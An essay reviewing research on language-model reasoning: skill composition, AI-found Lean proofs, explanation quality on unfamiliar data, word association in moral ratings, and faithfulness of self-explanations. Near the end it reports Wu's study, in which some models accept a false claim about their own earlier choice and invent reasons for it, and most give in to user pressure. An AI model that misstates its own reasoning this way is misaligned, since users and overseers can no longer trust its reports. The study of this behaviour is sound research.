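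Studies of mathematics have had mixed results in training models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models on each skill in a pair separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but they usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) had more success by training on combined problems, in which the answer to one question feeds into the next. Models trained on chains of two questions were more accurate on chains of three than models trained on single problems, scoring 69.4% against 40.3% for a model with 4 billion weights and 78.4% against 58.5% for one with 30 billion.

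A model's success on tasks that combine skills seems to depend on whether its training data includes examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems only if the model had earlier seen examples with two. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it had mastered the separate skills. The paper notes that another team got the opposite result and taught models to combine skills they had learned separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

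These results support one of the claims made by Zhao and colleagues, that training data shapes what a model can do with its reasoning steps. They also suggest that a model can learn how to form combinations if it sees enough varied examples. The letter models had little chance to learn this because they had at most three combinations to learn from.

### Computer-checked proofs of open problems

Zhao and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that apparent reasoning can emerge from "memorized or interpolated patterns in the training data rather than logical inference". If all of a model's reasoning came from such patterns, models should not be able to produce long, correct arguments for things nobody had worked out before.

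In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which computer scientists had used as a working assumption since 1999. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It states that, for some $c > 0$, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time. The AI found a method that takes $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, apart from smaller factors. That exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of $n$, so no such $c$ exists.

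The proof was written so that Lean, a program that checks each logical step, could verify it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, also in Lean, that an internal Claude model discovered. A month earlier, as Fortnow reports in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems in mathematics, also with a full version in Lean.

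These proofs show that the strong conclusion does not hold for current models. No training text contained them, because nobody had found them. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so their steps are valid, unlike the wrong steps that led to the right answer for the rotated APPLE. The definitions and many of the techniques were familiar, so the proofs could be called interpolation, but only if interpolation includes putting known pieces together in a new and valid way, which the letter models failed to do.

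The proofs are weaker evidence of how reliable a model's steps are in general. A system may go through many bad arguments before it finds one that survives checking, and the finished proof does not show that chain of thought. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, and Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. That rate is remarkably high for problems that had defeated mathematicians, but most attempts still failed. Mathematics also suits models unusually well, because it has a vast written record and a program can check the results both during training and afterwards. Although the theorems were new, models can practise this kind of task at length. No program can check a model's explanation of an essay grade or a moral judgement in the same way.

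The proofs also show that correct steps can make a poor explanation. Readers complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow replies that early versions of human proofs are often hard to read too. He finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model but is perhaps worse at finding them. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem was solved by an AI describes the proof as well written on the surface, but with little intuition and a lot of new notation. The online entry for Anthropic's proof is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". Within days of the 3-SAT result, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions that were easier to follow.

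### Do explanations become less convincing?

All of this evidence concerns correctness. People can't judge whether a string like NCCYR sounds convincing. Zhao and colleagues warn of "fluent nonsense", but they did not ask anyone to rate it. To learn whether explanations become less plausible on unfamiliar tests, researchers need explanations in ordinary language.

In an early study, *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhou and Tan (2021) trained a small model, much weaker than current ones, to explain whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 16 examples of each sentence pattern. They scored its explanations out of 100 by how much their wording overlapped with correct ones. The score fell from above 90 with familiar words and patterns to about 60 with new patterns, and to around 20 in the hardest cases with new words.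 When the words were new, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that weren't in the question. For example, when asked why "the chaplains near the singer needed the author" implies that the chaplains needed the author, the model gave an explanation about psychologists, a musician and some strategists. Such errors are easy to notice, but current models are far more fluent, so their failures may be much harder to spot.

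In a much larger study, *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained two open models with public pre-training data, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to judge whether a passage supports a statement and to explain the judgement. The training explanations were written either by people (the e-SNLI dataset) or by GPT-3 (e-FEVER). The researchers then tested the models on 19 other datasets covering similar questions about pairs of sentences, fact-checking, and detecting invented content in summaries.

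For three of the new datasets, 468 people rated 1,560 explanations from 13 versions of the models. The raters saw the correct judgement and decided whether the explanation justified it. "Yes" counted as 1, "weakly yes" as 2/3, "weakly no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Twelve of the 13 versions averaged between 0.59 and 0.68, close to "weakly yes", and the other averaged 0.41. Explanations scored highest on a dataset whose passages average 10 words and lowest on one whose passages average 361. Yang and colleagues think the length may explain the difference.

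People found these explanations passable on unfamiliar material, but they rated none from familiar material, so we can't tell whether the explanations had become less convincing. The researchers also chose only cases in which the model's judgement was right, so they did not test the most worrying possibility, a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues compared familiar and new material using a score from 0 to 1 produced by another language model. The table shows this score for two versions of OLMo-7B, along with the accuracy of their judgements, measured as an F1 score from 0 to 100.

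| Source of training explanations | Explanation score, familiar | Explanation score, new | Accuracy (F1), familiar | Accuracy (F1), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (e-SNLI) | 0.565 | 0.303 | 82.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-3 (e-FEVER) | 0.367 | 0.307 | 58.9 | 59.9 |

The explanation score of the version trained on human explanations fell by nearly half on new material. This automatic score is a rough guide, with a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings. The model that produces it was also trained on material from the same collection as e-SNLI, so it may give higher scores to explanations of that kind and lower scores to unfamiliar ones, which would exaggerate the fall.

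The version that learned from GPT-3's explanations is less prone to this problem. Its judgements were about as accurate on new material as on familiar material. Its explanation score was low to begin with and fell only slightly, from 0.367 to 0.307.

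## Do models judge the wording of a question rather than its meaning?

To tell whether a model follows word associations or meaning, researchers need a measure of how strongly words are associated and a test in which the associations and the meaning lead to different answers. The measure is fairly easy to get if the training text is public, but good tests are harder to write.

### Counting which words occur together

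The usual measure is a co-occurrence count, the number of times two words or names appear near each other in the training text. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) counted a pair whenever its members came within 50 words of each other, while *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted it whenever both fell in the same block of training text. Neither count depends on what the text says about the pair, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" add the same amount.

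Merullo and colleagues used these counts to explain why models represent some facts more neatly than others. Take the relation between musicians and instruments. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer holds a list of numbers $s$ for Miles Davis, and the last layer ends up with a list $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between do something complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close:

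$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ (a grid of numbers) and $b$ (a list) from eight examples of a relation and tested them on other pairs. In the main test, they used the formula to work out how to alter $s$ so that the model would, for example, predict "guitar" for Miles Davis. They scored each relation by the share of these edits that worked.

Across about two dozen factual relations, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count. The frequency of either name alone predicted it less well (0.66 and 0.59). For a model with 7 billion weights, scores were usually above 90% once the pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. For a model with 1 billion weights, the threshold was about 4,000 times. This held both early and late in training. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the larger model's score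 for them was 44%. Yet after seeing five examples, that model named the right constellation 84% of the time, so a model can answer correctly without representing the fact in the way this score measures.

The result makes association harder to separate from meaning. The formula works for musicians outside the eight examples, so it captures something about the relation itself, and frequently seeing words together seems to help a network learn what connects them. But the evidence is only a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model on text where the words appear together more or less often.

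Familiarity can also make it harder for a prompt to change a model's answer. Du and colleagues put sentences such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" in front of questions about 122 kinds of fact. They used 100 names for each kind, half of them real and half invented. For each name $e$ they calculated a susceptibility score:

$$\chi(e)=\sum_c p(c)\sum_a p(a\mid c,e)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,e)}{p(a\mid e)}$$

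Here $a$ is a possible answer and $c$ is the added sentence. The inner sum measures how far the sentence shifts the probabilities of the answers, and the outer sum averages this over all sentences. A score of 0 means none of the sentences changed the probabilities.

In a model with 6.9 billion weights, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference tended to be greater in larger models. Susceptibility had a weaker link with the training text, with a correlation of −0.23 with the number of times a name appeared near its answer. Common pairs were seldom easy to override, but susceptibility varied widely among rare pairs.

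This resistance can be reasonable. A person who knows that the capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana would also ignore the sentence about Oz. It becomes a fault when the prompt describes a situation where the familiar association no longer applies, as in the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday.

### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models judge moral scenarios by their wording rather than their meaning. They were responding to *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), in which Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. Its ratings had a correlation of .95 with people's, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model did so well because the scenarios used familiar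 wording. If so, changing the meaning while keeping most of the words should affect people's ratings more than a model's.

The researchers rewrote 30 of the scenarios in the form "Person X did this", then made a second version of each by changing a few words to give it a different meaning. They recruited 400 people in the United States, 374 of whom passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each person to rate either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (unethical) to +4 (ethical).

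GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur rated both versions ten times. Centaur is a version of that Llama model trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. The prompt contained the instructions people saw, some example scenarios with ratings, and then the scenarios to rate. The instructions warned that some words might seem surprising or bizarre and added, "These are not errors."

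| | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average shift in rating | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | .54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | .89 | 0.75 | .97 | .46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | 0.42 | .99 | .53 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | .80 | 1.18 | .99 | .64 |
| Centaur | .83 | 1.25 | .99 | .61 |

People changed their ratings by more than two points on average, while GPT-4o-mini changed its by less than half a point. All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the originals but much less on the reworded versions. The next table gives the average ratings for six of the scenarios.

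| Original and reworded version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner / its key | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Took a shortcut on / ran on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
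| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbor / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |

Changing one word of the 13-word sentence in the beard scenario removes the stated aim of humiliating the man. People's average rating rose by 3.42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.08. Schröder and colleagues argue that the model's rating barely moved because the other twelve words stayed the same.

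The correlations alone would be weak evidence for this. People rated every original scenario either at least 2.4 or below −1.9, so a model gets a high correlation just by rating each scenario on the same side of zero as people did. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites another experiment in which a model's average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, although its ratings differed from theirs on most scenarios.

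The ratings of individual scenarios are more informative. People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

GPT-4o-mini did respond to some changes, and its rating shifted most, by 2.37 points, when rats replaced stray cats. People commonly write about rats as pests, so the associations of the new word agree with the change in meaning. "Rightfully", by contrast, is an approving word that makes the campaign look worse, and the model's rating hardly moved. We would expect this pattern from a model that relies on associations, although two scenarios are far too few to establish that it does.

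### Other explanations for the ratings

The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur, the two models that came closest to people. Schröder and colleagues tested whether each model's correlation between original and reworded ratings was higher than people's .54. After they corrected for the number of tests, the difference was significant for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini but not for Llama (p = .277) or Centaur (p = .119).

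A second test did find a difference between people and the models. It used regression to predict ratings of the reworded versions from ratings of the originals. Separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than one shared line, both for Llama (p = .007) and for Centaur (p = .003). The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the shifts. A regression line shows how much of the original rating carries over to the new version, which is closer to what the researchers wanted to know.

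Even so, Llama and Centaur shifted their ratings more than half as much as people did. A model that responded only to the shared wording would barely have shifted its ratings, so these two must have responded somewhat to the changes.

The models' prompt also included example scenarios with ratings, which people did not see. If most of these examples were as clear-cut as the original scenarios, they may have led the models to choose numbers near the ends of the scale. Running the test again without the examples would show how much they affected the models' ratings.

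A model may also treat an unexpected word as a typing error. "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him" is an odd way to describe a shave, and the sentence would be more natural with "shame" in place of "shave". The instructions ruled out errors, but training on text full of mistakes could make a model likely to correct them anyway. Some people may have done the same. People gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which is surprisingly high unless many of them read "into" as "across".

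Some reworded scenarios have more than one sensible reading. The shave could be a favour, or someone could be shaving the elder against their will, in which case −3.82 is a reasonable rating. People's ratings of this version varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.26 points, so an average near zero can combine approval from some people with objections from others. A model whose rating reflects only one reading will be far from that average even if it took the new word into account.

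Schröder and colleagues also tested only one of two predictions that follow from their claim that models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning. They tested whether ratings shift little when the meaning changes while the words stay, but not whether ratings shift more when the words change while the meaning stays. Their conclusion needs the second test too, because a model that gives much the same rating to anything vaguely good or bad would produce the same result in the first, whether or not its ratings depended on the wording.

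They also didn't count how often the original phrases occur in the training text, which the companies behind these models haven't released. Researchers could use a model with public training data to check whether ratings are harder to shift when the original phrase is common, much as Du and colleagues did with names.

### A reply with clearer scenarios

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* that many of the reworded scenarios were bad questions. They single out "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten" and the elderly mosquito. If people can't make sense of a scenario, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model.

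The team took 72 scenarios from the 2023 study and wrote a new version of each, changing the harm done, the help given, the intention or the victim's vulnerability. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen-3-32B rated the same scenarios. Their ratings correlated with people's at between .97 and .98 on the originals and between .89 and .95 on the new versions. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new versions, not a significant difference.

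The paper addresses the wording problem by making the scenarios clearer. It also tests special instructions to the model, but for a different problem, estimating how widely people's answers vary. Schröder and colleagues tested two of the same models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and found correlations with people of .46 and .53 on reworded scenarios. Newer models therefore can't explain the whole improvement. The scenarios, and perhaps the prompts, must have made a difference.

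Dillion and colleagues then went back to the 30 earlier pairs. People found the reworded versions more confusing than the team's own new scenarios (average confusion ratings of 2.70 versus 1.58) and disagreed more about them. The table shows how much larger the models' average error was on the reworded versions than on the originals, before and after allowing for confusion and disagreement.

| Allowing for | Extra error on reworded versions | 95% interval |
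|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 points | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 points | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and disagreement | 0.44 points | −0.21 to 1.08 |

The last figure is not statistically significant, but the extra error may remain. With only 30 pairs, the estimate is imprecise, and its interval includes both no difference and the full 1.08 points.

Statistically adjusting for disagreement among people may also remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Suppose changing a word turns a plainly bad act into a debatable one. People will disagree more, and a model that keeps its original harsh rating will make a larger error. Because the same change causes both the disagreement and the error, the adjustment hides some of the model's failure. Dillion and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot rule out a real weakness on harder scenarios.

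They also suggest that people's averages were unstable on the confusing scenarios, but this can't explain much of the gap in the original study. About 187 people rated each version in that study. With a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, their average rating has a standard error of about 0.17 points, far smaller than most of the gaps between people and GPT-4o-mini in the second table.

Confusion is a better explanation for the mosquito than for the prisoners or the briefcase. The scenarios about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners and about finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its key are easy to understand, yet GPT-4o-mini rated both about as highly as the originals.

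The high correlations on the team's own new versions are good evidence that a model follows changes in meaning, but only if those changes moved people's ratings a long way. If a new version made a bad act only somewhat worse, a model could repeat its old rating and still agree well with people. Dillion and colleagues measured agreement and error on each version, but neither measure directly shows how far a model's rating moved when people's ratings did.

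GPT-5 can evidently tell when a scenario is strange. Its predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at .81 with people's own ratings, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5. This also counts against the idea that current models overlook odd wording, although GPT-5 could still silently correct the strange word before judging.

### Evidence from other tests and newer models

The four models in Schröder and colleagues' study are now old. Studies published in 2026 test more recent ones, but with different scenarios.

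Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save some hostages. They made three kinds of small but morally relevant changes to the dilemmas, such as replacing the hostages with "your family". Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. In a survey of 132 people, the three kinds of change had average effects of 8 to 12 points, so the models were, on average, about as responsive to the changes as people were.

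However, the models and people did not shift on the same scenarios. For the six models that Sauter and Schirmer list in detail, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the correlations between models' shifts and people's ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. These figures are rough because the survey covered only 20 scenarios, but they show that a model can shift as much as people do on average while reacting to different things.

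*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared the effects of adding a relevant or an irrelevant sentence to a story. In the story, Stephan, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues have misled customers. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, was asked to complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". At most 1% of its completions mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Adding a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised this to between 55% and 93%, depending on what he did in the story. With a control sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, the figure was 7% or less.

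The model clearly responded to the content of the added sentence, not just to the extra text. But a sentence about a grudge also contains words that often go with revenge, so a model relying on associations would pass this test too. The same is true of Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, where "your family" is associated with loyalty and protection. Scenarios like the one about rightfully convicted prisoners are harder tests, because the new word's usual associations suggest the wrong answer.

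Schröder and colleagues did not test cases in which the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added material that should make no difference, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

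This suggests that extra words don't easily distract current models. It doesn't rule out reliance on wording, because the added material left most of the original case in place. A model that picked out familiar phrases would find them in both versions. A complete paraphrase would be a better test.

Researchers have also looked inside models for parts that respond to single words. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and showed them to 14 open models. Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is". Some pairs concerned morality, and others concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence.

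Certain attention heads (units within the attention layers) helped produce the model's verdict for every kind of standard, whether or not the prompt contained "morally". On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten heads chosen at random. However, many of the features that had at first seemed to represent moral content responded mainly to the word "morally".

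These heads use the words that differ between the two phrases, so even fairly small models don't simply overlook a changed word. But "mocking" sounds bad in almost any sentence, so the heads might be responding either to the word's associations or to the act it describes. The result also comes only from models with at most 14 billion weights.

The clearest evidence that familiar wording can still mislead recent models comes from Fascendini's altered riddles, which models were more likely to get wrong if they had memorised the originals. But readers expect riddles to contain a trick, so models may follow wording less closely in ordinary questions.

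### What a rating leaves out

Schröder and colleagues asked for numerical ratings but not explanations, so their results are only indirect evidence that wording drives the explanations models give. GPT-4o-mini could have rated the shave −3.82 because it relied on the associations of the unchanged words, took "shave" for a typo of "shame", copied the style of the examples, or assumed that the elder had not agreed.

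The model's reasons might help to separate these possibilities. If it condemned Person X for humiliating the elder, it would be referring to something no longer in the scenario. An objection to shaving a man without his consent would instead be based on the new word, with a missing detail filled in. Asking the model to restate the scenario first would help to reveal whether it had silently corrected the word. Even then, the stated reason may not be what produced the rating, just as Claude's stated method of carrying the 1 was not what produced its answer of 95.

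## Do the reasons a model gives follow the words and choices in front of it?

A model that classifies a food recall as "biological" because the notice mentions salmonella is right to rely on that word, since the word is the evidence. A rationale is suspect when it relies on a word whose usual associations conflict with the meaning of the text, or when the model would have defended any answer that appeared in the conversation. The reworded moral scenarios produced ratings without reasons, so they don't show how often either happens, but several other studies did collect reasons.

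### Words that count for and against an answer

In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 classify three kinds of text and explain each decision. The model labelled 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), sorted 7,458 news items into four topics (AG News), and sorted 70,000 short descriptions into 15 categories such as album or company (WikiOntology). It got 96.5%, 84.7% and 96.9% of them right, respectively.

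To find out which words were good evidence, Patil trained much simpler classifiers on the same kinds of text. These give each word, or pair of adjacent words, a weight for each label and add up the weights. The contribution of a word $f$ in a text $x$ to a label $c$ is

$$\mathrm{TFIDF}(f,x)\times\beta_{c,f}$$

The first factor is high when the word is frequent in this text but rare in others, and $\beta_{c,f}$ is the weight the classifier has learned. The word supports the label if the product is positive and opposes it if the product is negative. In a film review, "superb" would probably support "positive" and "dull" would oppose it. For each text, Patil counted how many of the five strongest supporting words and the five strongest opposing words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the average shares for one of the two types of classifier, and the other gave the same pattern.

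| Dataset | Supporting words, right answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Opposing words, right answers | Opposing words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations contained fewer of the supporting words and more of the opposing ones. Patil takes this as a sign that explanations track the evidence in the text and aren't just made up afterwards. I don't think the second conclusion follows, because the text is still in the conversation when the model writes its explanation. An explanation made up entirely afterwards could use the same words.

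The paper is also unclear about which label the words support or oppose. It introduces them as evidence for or against the label DeepSeek-R1 chose, but describes the calculation using the label the simple classifier chose. This matters most for the wrong answers. Suppose the classifier correctly files a story about a football club's share price under business, and DeepSeek-R1 files it under sports because of the word "goal". If the calculation uses the classifier's label, "goal" counts as opposing evidence even though it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. The higher figures for opposing words would then mean only that the model's reasons match its own answers.

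If the labels are DeepSeek-R1's own, the result is odder, because the model would be mentioning more words that are evidence against its answer. It might be mentioning them to dismiss them, but the count wouldn't show this, since it records only whether a word appears. Texts that the model gets wrong also probably contain more mixed evidence.

Patil tested whether the words affect DeepSeek-R1's answers by removing them. On AG News, the model got 84.75% correct without the supporting words, 85.37% without randomly chosen words, and 87.68% without the opposing words. So its answers depend on these words, though only slightly on the supporting ones. Patil didn't test whether removing the words changes the explanations, so the evidence that the reasons depend on them is still only correlational.

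### Asking a model which words mattered

Another approach is to ask the model which words it relied on and then hide them. If those words mattered, the answer should change. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, proposed checks of this kind, which researchers can run without access to the model's internals.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The models classified 200 titles of food recalls by type of hazard and 200 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. After each answer, the researchers asked the model for the most important phrase, or for several if people had marked several in that text. They then hid the text a fifth at a time, starting either with the words the model had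 picked or with the rest. If the model had picked well, its answer should change early when those words were hidden first and late when they were hidden last.

The words the models picked overlapped with the words people had marked, and did fairly well when the researchers hid them. But the words people had marked also did well, even though those people had no access to the models' computation and knew only which words matter to the task. A model can therefore pass the test with the same general knowledge and no insight into how it reached its own answer, which is what Randl and colleagues think happens.

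They also compared the picks with estimates taken from inside the models, such as how much a small change in the numbers for each token would affect the answer. The picks matched some of these estimates for food recalls but none for film reviews. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) then reported a larger study in *Mind the Gap*, with a third task and models of up to 70 billion weights. They again found that the picks largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision. They call such an explanation the model's "guess", based on its training data. That fits the idea that models learn to explain from human explanations, but the researchers inferred the role of training data from the picks' resemblance to human judgement and did not vary the data.

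Brandl and Eberle (2024) made a similar comparison in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, with more favorable results. They found models' picks faithful at the level of single words.

I suspect the two teams disagree less about the facts than about what to call faithful. In both studies, hiding the words the model chose tends to change its answer. The more sceptical conclusion comes largely from comparing those words with the internal estimates. As Randl and colleagues point out, these estimates often give a lot of weight to punctuation, which a model may need to read a sentence but which nobody would offer as a reason. If a model's picks don't match an internal estimate, either could be wrong.

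A list of single words is also a limited explanation, since it can be faithful and still describe the model's reasoning poorly. "Salmonella" may decide the answer in both "contains salmonella" and "tested negative for salmonella", but picking out that word doesn't show how the model read the rest of the phrase.

The choice of cases probably also matters. Brandl and Eberle examined explanations only where the model had answered correctly. Randl and colleagues describe no such restriction, and their models were often wrong about food hazards, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.36 out of 1. A model that answers correctly has probably used much the same evidence as a person would, so an explanation that imitates human ones will tend to be accurate. When the model is wrong, such an explanation may cite words that had little to do with the answer. Patil found fewer supporting words in the explanations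 of wrong answers, which is at least consistent with this.

Differences between the tasks may also explain the gap. A food recall title averages 95 characters and has one or two words that matter, so there are few ways to choose badly. The film snippets average 344 characters, with up to six marked passages, and a review's mood can be spread across the whole snippet. Model size seems a less likely explanation, because the 2025 study still found the gap in much larger models.

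The test can also mislead. When the researchers hid an entire food recall title, the smallest model always answered "biological". It had already given that answer for 30% of the titles, so hiding words in those titles could not produce a lasting change, however well the model had picked the words. Another model answered "foreign bodies" for 92% of the blank titles, while the third usually replied that the text was missing. Part of each faithfulness score therefore reflects how the model responds when the title is blank.

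### Rewriting the text to change the answer

Randl and colleagues also asked the models for counterfactual explanations, in which a model rewrites each text, altering as few words as possible, so that its own answer would change. If changing one phrase in a review switches the model's answer from negative to positive, that phrase mattered. These explanations are easy to check, because the researchers can give the model the new version and see what it answers.

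| Model | Food recalls: rewrites that changed the answer | Film reviews: rewrites that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3-8B | 29% | 94% |

When the models failed on food recalls, they had often found the right word but edited it in a way that didn't help. The Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama replaced it with "E. coli", which is another biological hazard. The low scores are at least partly due to the instructions, which didn't name a target category. "Change your assessment" is vaguer for a recall, with six categories to choose from, than for a review that must be either positive or negative.

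To deal with this, the researchers in the 2025 study had the model write several varied rewrites, checked them, and kept one that worked. On average this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard way of estimating how much each part of an input contributes to an answer. The method is useful, but the evidence comes from the check rather than from the model's knowledge of itself, so a rewrite by a person or a different model would be just as informative if it passed.

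Larger models seem to be better at proposing the right change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that their rewrites more often changed their own answers and altered the words that people consider important. When the researchers used rationales to guide the rewriting, the edits became smaller and closer to human judgement but changed the models' answers less often, so a person judging by eye would probably have preferred the less faithful edits.

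### Defending a choice the model did not make

These tests all concern the words of the text. A rationale can also depend on the answer it is supposed to justify. The simplest way to test this is to change the answer and see whether the reasons change too.

Wu tested this by telling models they had preferred a response they had actually rejected. Each of the fifteen models judged 200 pairs of chatbot responses and gave its reasons. The user began the next message with "Great, so you preferred Response", followed by the wrong letter, and asked what made that response stronger. A control condition used the same wording with the right letter. In a third condition, the user named the right letter but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider.

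Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases, even though their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. People fall for a similar trick much more often.

In one example, DeepSeek-V3 reversed its reasons when it was falsely told which response it had preferred. It had first chosen Response B for trying to steer the discussion towards practical steps, and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told it had chosen A, it praised A for being focused and directly answering the request, and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent, though neither response had changed. This was the only one of the pilot's 100 false claims that DeepSeek-V3 failed to catch.

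A model may go along with the claim because the user has asked for an argument in favour of A, not because it has mistaken the claim for the truth. The third condition makes this plausible. In the 13 models where Wu ran it correctly, a median of 91.4% of the replies gave in to the user and switched to the other response, although the user had correctly stated the original choice. A model that gives in so readily might also leave a false statement uncorrected.

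Wu reports that models accepted the claim more readily when their original preference was weak. This is plausible, but Wu counted a preference as weak when it differed from that of the people who had originally compared the two responses. A model can disagree with those people and still have a strong preference.

When Wu cut the first reply down to just a letter, four models, including DeepSeek-R1, became significantly more likely to accept a false claim, and one became less likely to. The written reasons had apparently helped those four stick to their choice. The models that still caught nearly every false claim must have used the letter itself, or judged the two responses again and reached the same view.

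A model's response to a visible answer can also depend on who supposedly wrote it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model stuck to its first answer more when it could see it, but not when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. In that case, it changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This suggests that the model wasn't merely repeating whatever answer was on the page. The experiment measured only the model's answers, not its reasons for them.

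### Reasons for a random choice

In Wu's experiment the two responses differ in quality, so a model could have good reasons for its choice. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, a model has no good reason to pick one of the ten numbers over another.

After a random draw put one of the options into the conversation, the models' later reports agreed with it about 99% of the time. When the models explained that option, their reasons could follow only the choice visible in the conversation. The exception was when Shkolnikov had already supplied a reason, that option 8 was "an even-numbered option", which the models then repeated.

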